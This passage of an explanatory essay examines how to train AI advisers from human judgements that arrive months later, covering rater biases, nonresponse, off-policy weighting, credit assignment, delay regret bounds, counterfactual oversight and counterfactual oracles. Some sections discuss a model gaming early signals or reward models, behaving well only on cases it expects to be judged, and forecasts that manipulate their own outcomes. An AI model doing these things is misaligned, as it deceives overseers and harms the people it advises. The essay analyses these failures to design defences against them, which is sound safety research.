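The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing had systematically changed. Only trust has a p-value below the usual limit of .05, and this is weak evidence because five ratings were tested. If nothing had changed and the five tests were independent, there would still be about a 21% chance of at least one p-value of .045 or lower. A common correction for five tests lowers the limit to .01, and the p-value for trust is above that.

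The counts look like much stronger evidence than the p-values, but all 71 pairs came from eight people, and a single participant who grew stricter could account for many of the 29 falls in clarity. Seeing 29 falls and no rises would be almost impossible by chance if the pairs were independent. The p-value of .068 is what the usual approximate form of this test gives when four people's averages fall and nobody's rises, so the test probably compared people rather than conversations.

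The study also had no comparison group that rated the same answers again after two days without a matching email, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from what participants learned in between. People often answer the same question differently the second time, and a first rating of 5 can only stay the same or fall.

In interviews, some participants described evidence they had found since giving their first rating. One had told colleagues about a workplace policy with complete confidence because ChatGPT had described it, and a colleague then pointed out that the employer had repealed it. Another raised his ratings for relevance and accuracy after reading several papers on his school project.

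One participant, though, said that answering the surveys had made her notice how readily the model agreed with her, and she became more critical of its praise. Her later ratings may be wiser, but they no longer show how an ordinary user would rate the model. If developers ask the bookkeeper every month whether the advice was good, they may similarly teach her to look for faults in it.

### When good advice turns out badly

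The developers want the bookkeeper to rate the advice, but after a year she knows how the job went and may rate that instead. People tend to do this even when they judge other people's decisions. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students rated this decision 0.85 on average if the man lived and −0.05 if he died. Across seven pairs of cases that differed only in the outcome, ratings averaged 0.70 higher after a success.

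The students knew the odds, and the physician knew nothing more than they did. Showing assessors what was known at the time therefore doesn't remove outcome bias. It might still reduce the bias, but this experiment can't show whether it does, because everyone who rated the decision knew the odds.

Baron and Hershey found the same pattern with bets on a fair roulette wheel, where nobody could suspect the decision-maker of secret knowledge. One man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The outcome of the option he had not chosen also affected the ratings. If he took the $200, people rated his choice 15.1 when the bet would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won. The bookkeeper might likewise think better of the advice if she heard that the insurer had dismissed half its accounts department.

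Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one outcome. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. Even among the 44 participants who said the outcome should not count, it scored 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure. Most participants thought the outcome should count, although seven of the eight students asked in the original study had said it should not. Many assessors may therefore disagree if developers tell them to ignore the outcome.

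Drawing attention to the reasoning may work better than supplying the facts. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Sezer and others in which outcome bias fell when raters' attention was first drawn to the decision-makers' intentions. The developers could show the bookkeeper the adviser's reasons from the first March and ask her to comment on them before she gives a score.

However, Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result is fair evidence of a bad decision when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. The bookkeeper can read the advice but can't see what it was based on, so if the family firm had gone bankrupt in April, she would have some reason to suspect that the adviser had missed a warning.

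### How many judgements it takes to average out luck

Outcome bias matters less for training than for judging one physician, provided there are enough cases. Suppose advice A turns out well 70% of the time and advice B 60% of the time, and assessors give 8 after a good outcome and 4 after a bad one. The average rating is then 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.8 for A and 6.4 for B. The better advice gets the higher average rating, even though no assessor considered whether the advice was sound.

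Single cases are much less informative. If the developers compare one person who followed A with one who followed B, A has the better result 28% of the time, B has it 18% of the time, and the two tie in the remaining 54%. Among the pairs with a winner, about two in five favour the worse advice. The number of judged cases needed for each kind of advice is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

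Here p and q are the two success rates. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With p = 0.7 and q = 0.6, n = 7.84 × 0.45 / 0.01, or about 350 cases for each kind of advice. If A succeeded only 65% of the time, the developers would need about 1,470 for each.

The job adviser described earlier receives about 330 later assessments a month. Even if all of them concerned either A or B, collecting enough replies for this one comparison would take more than two months, after the first year of waiting. A reward model can pool similar cases, so the developers don't need 350 bookkeepers with identical job offers. But people with similar offers often want different things, which limits how much pooling helps.

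Rare harm is even harder to detect. If a certain kind of advice ruins one person in a thousand, a month with 330 replies has about a 72% chance of including no such case, which would make the advice look safe.

An assessor who judged the reasoning and ignored the result would avoid most of this noise, but she would have to work out what the adviser could reasonably have predicted, and a persuasive explanation could mislead her again. Which of these problems developers face depends on the question they ask. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) predicts that different ways of asking about values will interact differently with people's biases. It suggests that asking which of two options someone prefers may work less well than asking which she prefers in light of a particular argument. The bookkeeper can answer "How was your year?" well, and the effects of luck average out over many people.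 Developers would need fewer replies to "Was the advice sound, given what the adviser knew?" if she could answer it well, but the experiments on outcome bias suggest that how her year went would still influence her answer.

### What people think they could have foreseen

To judge whether the adviser should have warned her about the training course, the bookkeeper has to remember how likely a cancellation seemed in the first March. Once people know what happened, they tend to think it was more likely all along. This hindsight bias can add to outcome bias, because people are more inclined to blame someone for a failure that seems predictable.

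*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003; first published in 1975) tested this with students in Israel. They read short descriptions of unfamiliar events and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One passage described a war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Readers who did not know the result gave a British victory a probability of 33.8%, while readers who had been told that Britain won gave it 57.2%. Over 24 such comparisons, learning an outcome raised its estimated probability by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

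In a second experiment, Fischhoff told people the outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. Everyone in both experiments had the same description of the situation, so access to the earlier evidence did not remove this bias either.

People also misremember their own predictions. In another study Fischhoff describes, people predicted what would happen on President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to recall their predictions. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not.

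These famous results have a mixed replication record. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's register of repeated studies, lists three attempts. One from 2021, with 890 participants, found the bias again when people had to ignore what they knew, but attempts in 2024 and 2025 failed. It is therefore hard to predict how large the bias will be in any particular follow-up scheme.

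Some remedies for hindsight bias look promising. Munnich, Hoffmann and colleagues note in *Learning to Consider Alternative Causes* that several researchers have neutralised it by prompting people to consider other ways things could have turned out. Hertwig, Fanselow and Hoffrage (2003) cite in *Hindsight bias* a 1991 analysis of many studies, which found that people with more experience of a task show less of the bias. This might favour paid assessors who review hundreds of cases over a bookkeeper who changes jobs twice in a decade, although they would know less about what she wanted.

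The simplest precaution is to write the forecast down. The developers can ask the bookkeeper in the first March how likely she thinks the course is to go ahead, and why, and a year later show her what she answered. Giving a reason at the time strengthens people's memory of a forecast and can reduce the bias. BITE similarly keeps a dated record of the first rating, so nobody has to reconstruct it from memory.

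### The best moment and the last one

Even when a question is only about the year itself, people have to answer it from memory. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues had people hold a hand in painfully cold water twice. One trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The other began the same way but continued for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, roughly two thirds chose the longer one, even though it involved more pain in total. People seem to judge a remembered experience largely by its most intense moment and its end, and to give little weight to how long it lasted.

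Suppose the bookkeeper would have rated each of her eight months under the old owner 6 and each of her four months under his daughter 9, an average of 7 for the year. If she rated the year only by its best month and its last month, she would give it a 9, and the developers would credit the adviser with a much better year than she had. If the owner had handed the firm to an unpleasant nephew instead, the same habit would pull her rating down.

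Showing her what the adviser knew in the first March would not help here, because the distortion affects her memory of the job, not the decision. Short ratings during the year would help, since the developers could average them. But the average may not be what she cares about. She still works at the firm, and she may reasonably give more weight to how things are now than to a dull summer that is over.

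### The people who never answer

In the BITE study, 111 of the 182 conversations never received a complete pair of ratings. Some had no matching email, and users could ignore the windows. The study also missed conversations that participants had on their phones. People's reasons for not answering are often related to how things went, so the missing cases may differ from the others, which would bias the results as well as shrink the sample.

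Suppose the job adviser's developers write to 1,000 people and 330 reply, of whom 250 are glad they took the advice. That is 76% of the replies. If none of the 670 people who didn't reply are glad, the figure for the whole group is 25%, and if all of them are, it is 92%. The developers can't tell from the replies alone where in that range it lies. Someone who left the family firm after three miserable months may delete any message that reminds her of it, or she may be more eager than most to reply.

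The damage is worse when the pattern of who replies differs between kinds of advice. Suppose 60% of people are happy at insurers and 60% at family firms, so neither recommendation is better. Everyone is 40% likely to reply except unhappy people at family firms, who are only 20% likely to, perhaps because they feel disloyal to an owner they know. For every 1,000 people in each group, the developers receive 240 happy and 160 unhappy replies about insurers, and 240 happy and 80 unhappy replies about family firms, so insurers seem to satisfy 60% of people and family firms 75%. Training on these replies would teach the adviser to recommend family firms. Writing to ten times as many people would not correct the error, and would make it look more certain.

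Developers can correct for differences they can see between the people who reply and those who don't. If people under 30 reply half as often as older people, each of their replies can count twice. This works only if happy and unhappy people of the same age are equally likely to reply, which the developers usually can't check. A better method is to follow up with a random sample of the people who didn't reply. In the first example, the developers could telephone 67 of those 670 people. If they reached all 67 and 40% were glad, the estimate for the whole group would fall from 76% to about 52%.

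### What follow-up asks of people

BITE needs access to a user's conversations and email to time its follow-up questions. It also records the sites she visits, with times and page titles, because this can help explain why a rating changed. Gebreegziabher and colleagues limit the intrusion by keeping the browsing record on the user's computer. At each follow-up, BITE prompts the user for permission to share only her visits to related sites between the conversation and the email. Most participants were comfortable with this, though three wanted finer control, such as approving individual web addresses.

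All eight had volunteered for a study of their use of AI, so the general public would probably be less comfortable. Refusals can also skew the sample. People who asked about a divorce or a debt have more reason to decline than people who asked about a hotel, and bad advice may do the most harm in their cases.

Each participant received between $40 and $100 for joining an introductory video call, answering the pop-up questions and filling in a daily diary. That comes to about $4.50 to $11 for each completed pair of ratings. At the lower price, the roughly five million scores used to train DeepSeek-R1 would cost more than $20 million.

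A job adviser needs much less personal data. In the first March, it can ask the bookkeeper whether the developers may write to her in a year, and she can agree without sharing her inbox or browsing history. Answering that one message will take her a few minutes. But she will learn in June that the course is off, and she may have half forgotten it by the time the developers write. They could write in June as well, though each extra message gives her another reason to stop replying.

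## Learning while the judgement is still outstanding

Suppose a large advice service selects 1,000 cases a day for people to judge a year later. After the first year, 365,000 cases are awaiting judgement at any time. If the developers replace the model every three months, each judgement is about advice from a model about four versions old, and the current model may no longer give that kind of advice.

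The developers have to keep the conversation for every outstanding case. They should also record how likely the old version was to give its answer, because they will need that probability when the judgement arrives.

### Applying old assessments to a new model

An assessment of an old version is still useful if the new version gives some of the same answers. The standard way to use it is importance weighting, which multiplies each rating by

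weight = probability of the answer under the new version / probability of the answer under the old version

Suppose the old adviser recommended family firms to half of its clients and insurers to the other half, and people rated the family firm recommendations 7 on average and the insurer recommendations 6. The new version recommends family firms 80% of the time, so ratings of family firms get a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and ratings of insurers get 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The weighted average is 0.5 × 1.6 × 7 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 6 = 6.8, which is the average rating the new version would get if nothing else had changed.

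The method becomes unreliable as the versions diverge, because a few ratings come to dominate the average. A common measure of the damage is the effective number of ratings:

effective number = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

With 330 ratings and the weights above, the effective number of ratings is about 243. If the old version had recommended family firms 10% of the time and the new one did so 90% of the time, the effective number would be about 41. The 33 ratings of family firms would each have a weight of 9, so one unusually unhappy person would noticeably lower the estimate. If the old version had never recommended family firms, there would be no ratings of them to reweight.

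Long answers make this much worse. A language model produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the new version makes each of 200 tokens 5% more likely, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. If it makes each of them 5% less likely, the weight is about 1/28,500.

PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm from the shopping experiments, avoids such extremes by calculating the ratio separately for each token and limiting its effect. The limits are commonly 0.8 and 1.2. Once the new version makes a token more than 1.2 times as likely as the old one did, a favourable judgement no longer raises that token's probability. This keeps training stable, but after four generations many old judgements would have no effect.

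Developers can instead fit a reward model to the old assessments and use it to score the new version's answers. This avoids the need for the weights, but the reward model has to score answers unlike the ones people judged. Neither method corrects for changes in the world, such as insurers starting to dismiss people.

### Training on a best guess

With a provisional reward, training can start at once, and the developers revise the reward as evidence arrives.

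Suppose the adviser recommends a start-up to a warehouse manager, and the developers guess that on a scale from 0 to 1 she will eventually rate the advice 0.8. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, they change the model by

step size × reward × g

where g is the direction of change that makes this answer more likely. A year later she rates the advice 0.3. The correction is 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5, so the developers train on the same answer again with a reward of −0.5. If g hasn't changed, the two updates add up to exactly the update that a reward of 0.3 would have produced. In practice the model has changed in the meantime, so the second update only roughly corrects the first. Nor does it help the people who received advice during that year from a model trained on the 0.8.

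The correction can also come in stages. If the developers hear after three months that the start-up has cut her hours, they might lower the estimate to 0.6 and apply a correction of −0.2. The final rating then requires another correction of −0.3. The rewards add up to the final rating however many revisions there are.

Corrections also show whether the guesses are any good. A single correction of −0.5 may be bad luck, but an average of −0.5 over a hundred start-up cases means the developers have been far too optimistic about start-ups. They can then lower the provisional rewards for all start-up cases still awaiting judgement.

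In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra imagines a company that trains a powerful model on many different tasks with human feedback. A commenter on the post guessed that a company in a race would prefer training it could finish quickly, so the model would care mostly about near-term results. He knew that rewards could be changed retroactively, but doubted that companies would do this by default.

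The reply was that they probably would. Even if a task took only an hour, the company would want to calculate its reward as late as possible, because this would make the model better at long-range planning. This wouldn't have to slow training down, since the company could reward the model immediately with its best guess and keep editing the reward. The reader accepted this, but asked whether the model might then care about outcomes months away, which he thought could be dangerous.

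Neither side offered an experiment. The reply is right that training needn't pause until the assessments arrive, but the quality of training before then depends entirely on how good the guesses are.

### Predicting the late result from early signs

Developers can improve their guesses by using surrogates, which are early signs that predict the late result. For a job, these might include how the person rates it after a month, whether she has passed her probation, and how often she works late. Using past cases where both are known, the developers fit a model that predicts the later assessment from the early signs. The economist Susan Athey and colleagues call such a prediction a surrogate index when it combines several early signs to estimate the long-term effect of a treatment or policy.

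The index gives the right answer only under a demanding condition. Once the early signs are known, knowing which advice the person received must not improve the prediction:

P(later assessment | early signs, advice) = P(later assessment | early signs)

Any effect of the advice on the later assessment must come through the early signs. The relationship between early signs and later assessments must also be the same in the new cases as in the old ones. Finally, the people who receive each kind of advice must be comparable, which the developers can ensure by assigning the advice at random.

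Suppose the past cases mostly involve established employers. People who rated their job 8 after a month rated the advice 7.5 on average after a year, and people who rated their job 6 rated the advice 6.0. A new version of the adviser starts recommending start-ups, where the first month is exciting and people rate their job 8, so the index predicts 7.5. But a third of these start-ups close within the year, and the people who lose their jobs rate the advice 2. If the rest rate it 7.5, the true average is about 5.7, which is lower than the 6.0 predicted for the dull insurer, where people rate their job 6 after a month.

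The condition fails here because a start-up's risk of closing affects the later assessment but doesn't show in the first month's rating. The developers could add each employer's cash reserves to the early signs. But training will keep producing advice that improves the early signs without improving how the year turns out, just as it produces answers that a reward model overrates. An index that worked well for the old adviser can therefore fail for the new one.

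### Filling in a hotel's missing revenue

A hotel that sets its prices each day has a similar problem on a shorter timescale. It knows immediately who has booked, but guests cancel or change their bookings 1 to 14 days later, and these changes account for 20–40% of total revenue. *Choice-Model-Assisted Q-learning for Delayed-Feedback Revenue Management* (Shen and Jaillet, 2026) compares two ways of learning prices under these conditions, both scored by revenue rather than human judgement. One keeps each case in a buffer until its outcome is known. The other uses a statistical model of customers' choices to predict the cancellations and changes, adds the predicted revenue to the known revenue, and trains on the total immediately.

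Both methods used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run revenue from charging each price when a given number of rooms is free. Shen and Jaillet fitted the choice model to 61,619 bookings and ran the experiments in a simulator calibrated on the same data. The model's average error was below 2% of mean booking revenue, but about 12% on the delayed part, which it had to predict.

| Conditions in the simulator | Effect of filling in the delayed revenue |
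|---|---|
| Same as in training | No detectable difference at any of seven checkpoints |
| Demand 15% lower | 12.4% more revenue |
| Competition 15% stronger | 9.6% less revenue |
| Customers behave in ways the choice model can't represent | 1.4–2.6% less revenue in all three tests |

Under ordinary conditions, training immediately had no measurable advantage over waiting, even early on, perhaps because a delay of at most two weeks did little harm. Shen and Jaillet also report ten comparisons under changed demand or competition, though they count the unchanged baseline twice. Filling in the revenue led to higher revenue in five of the ten. The losses under high demand and stronger competition were no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

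In one of the three tests in the last row, the simulated guests came from two groups that differed in price sensitivity, while the choice model assumed a single type of guest. More data from the same simulator would not have helped, because this method never replaces its predictions with the revenue that later arrives.

A theorem in the paper bounds the resulting error. If the filled-in rewards are wrong by at most ε, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, the long-run value that Q-learning settles on can be wrong by an amount on the order of ε / (1 − γ), or about ten times ε if γ is 0.9. Errors in predicting how many rooms will be free add another term, which matters more in the hotel. The theorem assumes that the choice model stays fixed, rewards are bounded, and the learner keeps a separate value for every combination of price and free rooms and tries all of them often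 enough. The experiments used a neural network instead of separate values, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them.

Shen and Jaillet advise hotels to compare the predictions with the outcomes as they arrive, and to go back to waiting if the predictions get worse. Developers of a job adviser would have to wait a year to make the first comparison.

### Which action earned the judgement

Even when the final rating arrives, the developers don't know which of the adviser's actions led to it. The adviser may have asked the bookkeeper about her commute, overlooked the risk to the training course and then recommended the family firm. Her single rating of 7 covers all three, which makes credit assignment hard.

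The delay is much shorter in TAMER, a method that Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in the late 2000s. A person watches an agent and signals approval or disapproval, and the agent learns to predict these signals and choose the actions that earn approval. People need a moment to react, and a fast agent may have acted several times by then, so TAMER divides each signal among the recent actions according to how likely each one is to have prompted it. If the last three actions have a 20%, 50% and 30% chance of being the cause, they get those shares of the credit. This works because human reaction times are fairly predictable, but no similar pattern links a rating given after a year to one sentence in a conversation.

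Even a delay of several seconds causes trouble when the person's attention varies. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) studies experts who supervise a robot or vehicle and take over when it makes mistakes. If the expert takes over just before the robot hits a tree, the robot learns how to avoid trees at the last moment but not how to stay on the path.

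Their method assumes that the expert intervenes when the errors in a recent stretch of driving add up to more than she will tolerate. A stretch that made her intervene should therefore have a higher total cost than one that did not, provided she was at least as tolerant when she intervened. The method learns a cost for each action from many such comparisons, applying the sigmoid formula for reward models to the total costs of the two stretches. It needs some information about how late each intervention was, which human experts can provide afterwards. Zhu and colleagues report fewer crashes in simulated driving than with methods that ignore the delay.

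Language agents may take dozens of actions before they receive any score. Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026), in *RELACE*, use the outcome itself to distribute the credit. After an agent has finished a task, they calculate how likely the model was to take each of its actions given what it knew at the time. They then add the final outcome to the prompt and calculate the likelihood of the same action again:

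ratio = likelihood with the outcome / likelihood without it

Suppose that knowing the outcome changes the likelihoods of three actions from 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5 to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.25. The ratios of new to old likelihood are 1, 2 and 0.5. Dividing them by their average of 1.17 gives weights of 0.86, 1.71 and 0.43, which the method keeps within fixed limits. It multiplies the final reward by these weights, with a discount for actions taken long before the end, and compares the result with that of other actions taken from the same situation. The second action gets the most credit because its likelihood doubled once the outcome was known.

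With a small model of 1.5 billion parameters, RELACE completed 96.35% of tasks in a simulated household and 79.43% in a simulated web shop. These rates are 5.47 and 5.60 percentage points higher than those of an earlier method that also compares actions from matching situations, though Chakrabarti and Indurthi took that method's results from another publication. When an attempt fails completely, the final reward is zero and so are all the weighted rewards, so the weights don't help to find the mistake.

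Chakrabarti and Indurthi say that the weights measure relevance, not causal contribution, and the difference would matter for advice. Suppose the adviser had mentioned in passing that the owner's daughter might take over, and she later did. The model would assign that remark a much higher probability once it was given the outcome. RELACE could then give the remark a large share of the credit for the bookkeeper's 7, even if it was a guess that had no influence on her decision. This resembles the hindsight bias that Fischhoff found in people.

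Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, train a model without a score. After each action, a copy of the model receives the result, such as an error message, and the original learns to imitate what the copy would have done with that knowledge. The original also learns to predict the results of its actions. On simulated customer-service tasks, the method succeeded 4.1 percentage points more often than a standard method that trains on rewards. Guo and colleagues mention another 2026 method that uses the user's next message in place of the tool's output. The user's message is closer to a human judgement, but it still arrives during the conversation.

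| Method | What the learner receives | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| TAMER | Approval or disapproval | A person who is watching |
| Zhu and colleagues | A takeover of the controls | An expert, human in some tests |
| Chakrabarti and Indurthi | A score for the finished task | An automatic check |
| Guo and colleagues | Tool outputs and other results | Software, without a score |
| Shen and Jaillet | Revenue after cancellations | A simulated hotel |

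Only the first two methods use people's reactions, which arrive within seconds or minutes. The results for language agents therefore show that knowing an outcome can help to distribute credit, but they do not show how well this works when the outcome is a person's opinion a year later.

### What delay costs in theory

Regret measures how much reward a learner loses by not knowing the best strategy from the start. It is the total reward the best fixed strategy in hindsight would have earned, minus the total reward the learner received. If average regret per decision falls towards zero, the learner eventually does about as well per decision as that strategy.

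Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, show that the cost of delay depends on how the rewards arise. In what they call the stochastic case, each kind of advice has a fixed distribution of results, and every case is an independent draw from it. The learner chooses among a finite number of options, and delays don't depend on the results. Then:

expected regret with delay ≤ expected regret without delay + sum over the options of (loss per use × largest expected backlog for that option)

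Suppose again that advice A succeeds 70% of the time and advice B 60% of the time, so each use of B loses 0.1 successes on average. With at most 365,000 cases outstanding, the delay loses no more than 36,500 successes, the same as giving everybody the worse advice for the first year. Over ten years and 3.65 million cases, that is at most 0.01 successes per case.

The proof uses the fact that any two results of the same advice are interchangeable. The algorithm keeps a separate queue of results for each option. When the underlying learner selects A, the algorithm gives it a stored result for A if there is one, and otherwise advises another person to do A. The learner therefore runs as it would if there were no delay.

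In the adversarial case, the rewards can follow any sequence, including one that changes just as the learner catches on. If an algorithm's regret after n decisions without delay is at most f(n), then with a constant delay of d decisions Joulani and colleagues can guarantee only

expected regret ≤ (d + 1) × f(n / (d + 1))

They assume that the delays don't depend on the learner's choices and that f rises ever more slowly, as √n does. With f(n) = √n, a delay of d decisions multiplies the limit by √(d + 1), which is about 604 when d is 365,000. This raises the limit for the same ten years from about 1,900 to about 1.15 million, or 0.32 per case.

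To achieve this, the algorithm runs many copies of the learner, and each copy waits for the result of its last decision before it makes another. The advice service would need 365,001 copies, each of which would advise about one person a year and learn nothing from the others. Joulani and colleagues don't know whether a better algorithm exists for learners that see only the result of the option they chose. They have matching lower bounds only for learners that also see what every other option would have earned. The advice service doesn't see this, because the bookkeeper never finds out what her year at the insurer would have been like.

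Individual delays can be arbitrarily long in both cases if they are drawn independently from one distribution with a finite average. Real assessments are unlikely to meet the assumption that delays don't depend on results. Someone who leaves after three weeks may complain at once, while satisfied people wait for the yearly message, so early results make the advice look worse than it is.

The job market probably lies between the two cases, since it changes over time but not in order to defeat the adviser. It may also contain other learning systems. In *Learning from Delayed Feedback in Games via Extra Prediction*, Fujimoto, Abe and Ariu (2025) study players who learn at the same time and affect each other's rewards. One successful type of learner assumes that the next rewards will resemble the latest ones. When all players learn this way without delay, their combined regret stays below a constant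 however long they play. In a simple two-player game, even a one-round delay makes their combined regret grow with the square root of the number of rounds.

If the delay is m rounds, the players can restore the constant limit by giving the latest rewards a weight of m + 1 in their predictions. The limit then grows with the square of m, and the players have to learn in smaller steps, 66 times smaller for a delay of ten rounds. These results assume that every player uses the same algorithm and sees what each of their options would have earned. The proof that one round of delay does harm also removes the usual constraints on the players' strategies, but experiments with those constraints showed the same effect.

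### When there is no limit on the delay

Some consequences take decades to appear, and some people never reply when asked for a judgement. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) examines what a learner can still achieve when delays in feedback keep growing. Garrabrant and his colleagues wanted to predict the results of computations too large to run, but the mathematics also applies to predicting late human judgements.

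In their main example, a forecaster predicts a series of fair coin tosses. She predicts the first coin once before she sees it, the second ten times, the third a hundred times and the fourth a thousand times. Her penalty each time is the squared difference between her stated probability of heads and the result, which counts as 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The best forecast is always 0.5, which gives a penalty of 0.25 per prediction. A gambler who always forecasts heads gets a penalty of 0 when he is right and 1 when he is wrong.

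Suppose the fourth coin comes up heads. After 1,111 predictions the honest forecaster has lost about 278. The gambler has lost at most 111, even if he was wrong about all three earlier coins, because the last coin accounts for nine tenths of the predictions. If the next coin comes up tails, he falls far behind again. If a second gambler always forecasts tails, one or the other of the two will repeatedly beat any forecaster by a wide margin. So no learner can guarantee that its average regret against both gamblers will fall to zero. Giving later predictions less weight solves the problem for this sequence, but not for one in which the runs grow faster.

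The advice service's 365,000 outstanding cases could behave like one of these coins. If the economy booms, nearly everyone who took a risky job will be glad, and an adviser that always recommends risk will look excellent in hundreds of thousands of assessments. Because those assessments all depend on the same boom, they are much weaker evidence than their number suggests.

Garrabrant and colleagues propose an algorithm called EvOp. To compare two forecasters, it counts one prediction on which they disagree, then waits until the outcome is known before counting another, so repeated predictions of the same outcome count at most once. If one of the available forecasters makes the best possible predictions on some series of cases, EvOp's predictions on that series get arbitrarily close to that forecaster's in the long run. The proof assumes that the outcomes follow some probability distribution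 and that the penalty for inaccurate predictions meets certain conditions, which squared error does. EvOp has no such guarantee when the best available forecaster is good but falls short of the best possible predictions.

EvOp is also extremely slow. With a fixed delay of a year, it could count about one case a year when comparing two forecasters, or about ten in a decade. For growing delays, Garrabrant and colleagues write that calling their bounds on its speed "weak" is an understatement.

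The guarantee also requires that every outcome the best forecaster predicts is eventually revealed. A forecaster may decline to predict some cases, so the guarantee can still hold when some people never answer, but only if the forecaster can recognise those people in advance.

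## Judging a random sample and predicting the rest

An advice service that helps a million people a month can't ask all of them a year later how things went, but it can ask a small random sample, train a model on their answers, and use it to predict everyone else's.

Paul Christiano, who posed the reward engineering problem, developed this idea for AI systems that make decisions faster than people can check them. In Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, an essay from his blog, he describes a system that consults a person about a tiny share of its decisions and otherwise does what it predicts she would have told it to do. Each decision goes through these steps:

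1. The system predicts what judgement a person would give if somebody asked her about this case.
2. It acts on the prediction as if she had already given that judgement.
3. A random draw selects a few cases for real judgement. Christiano's example is a probability of 0.001%, or one case in 100,000.
4. For each selected case, a person receives the relevant context and judges it. She can take hours, and her judgement can arrive long after the decision.
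5. The developers train the predictor on her judgement.

Christiano calls this counterfactual oversight, because the system usually relies on a judgement that nobody gives. The system doesn't have to wait for the judgement before making a decision, so he suggests that even a democratic vote could supply it. The bookkeeper could likewise give her judgement after a year at the family firm, and the predictor would learn to estimate these later assessments. For people outside the sample, the predictor's estimate serves as a provisional reward, and no real assessment ever replaces it.

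The number of cases people need to judge depends on how capable the predictor is. A capable predictor can infer judgements from related information. For example, someone who has heard a colleague say "please be careful with those boxes" knows the colleague would object to dropping one, without having seen it happen. A weak predictor needs many direct examples, though similar systems can share them. The assessors also need to judge enough cases to remember what they are supposed to be doing.

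Christiano proposes a test of whether the AI system predicts well enough. Developers record the circumstances of some decisions and have people think about those decisions at length. They then compare how well the system and a person deciding quickly predict the conclusions these people reach. If the system predicts better, he argues, the case for putting a hurried person in charge becomes much weaker.

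### Why the sample comes from real use

Developers usually collect judged examples, train a model on them and then release it. In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano describes two ways this can go wrong. The world may change after the developers collect the examples, or the examples may contain a coincidence that the model learns as a rule. Suppose the developers of the job adviser collected all their ratings in one city, where family firms happened to be close to people's homes. The model might learn that people like family firms, when they actually liked the short commute.

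Counterfactual oversight draws its training cases from the cases the system handles in use, so people with long commutes to family firms make up the same share of the training data as of the users. The cases are drawn after the system has handled them, and it can't predict which will be drawn, so it can't behave well only on the ones people will judge. Christiano concludes that a system that behaves well on the judged cases must also behave well on the others. He would be surprised if researchers ever needed cryptographically secure random numbers to choose their samples, and expects simpler precautions to be enough in most practical cases.

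A long delay before assessment weakens this guarantee, because today's judgements cover a random sample of last year's cases, and the current version may give different advice.

### A forecast that nobody reads

Random sampling doesn't prevent a forecast from changing the outcome it predicts. If investors trust a system's forecast that a company will fail, they may withdraw their money and make the forecast come true. Training that rewards accuracy would then reward the system for causing the failure.

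Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a remedy for oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions. Occasionally and at random, an "erasure" hides the oracle's answer from everybody. An automatic system stores the answer, waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it. In all other cases the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads its answer. The reward is

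R = I_E × S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity to predict, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if the average score is highest when the answer equals the expected value of F. One example is −(F − o)², the squared error with a minus sign. Suppose F is the rating a person will give her new job, and it is equally likely to be 4 or 8. An answer of 6 always scores −4. An answer of 8 scores 0 half the time and −16 the other half, for an average of −8.

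Armstrong and O'Rourke give a general recipe for such rules. For any strictly convex function g with slope g′, the rule S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o) is proper. Choosing g(o) = o² gives the squared-error score plus F², which the oracle's answer doesn't affect.

Because only erased answers earn a reward, the best answer is the expected value of F in cases where nobody reads the answer. Influencing people can't raise an answer's score if the scoring system is secure.

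Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the network's prediction became public, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. For a company that would have earned 6, publishing a prediction of 6 raised the profit to 7.8. A system trained on profits after publication could settle on a prediction of 10.5, which would be correct, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle learned to predict 6. Its error fell to zero in the erased cases but not in the published ones, where its predictions affected the profits.

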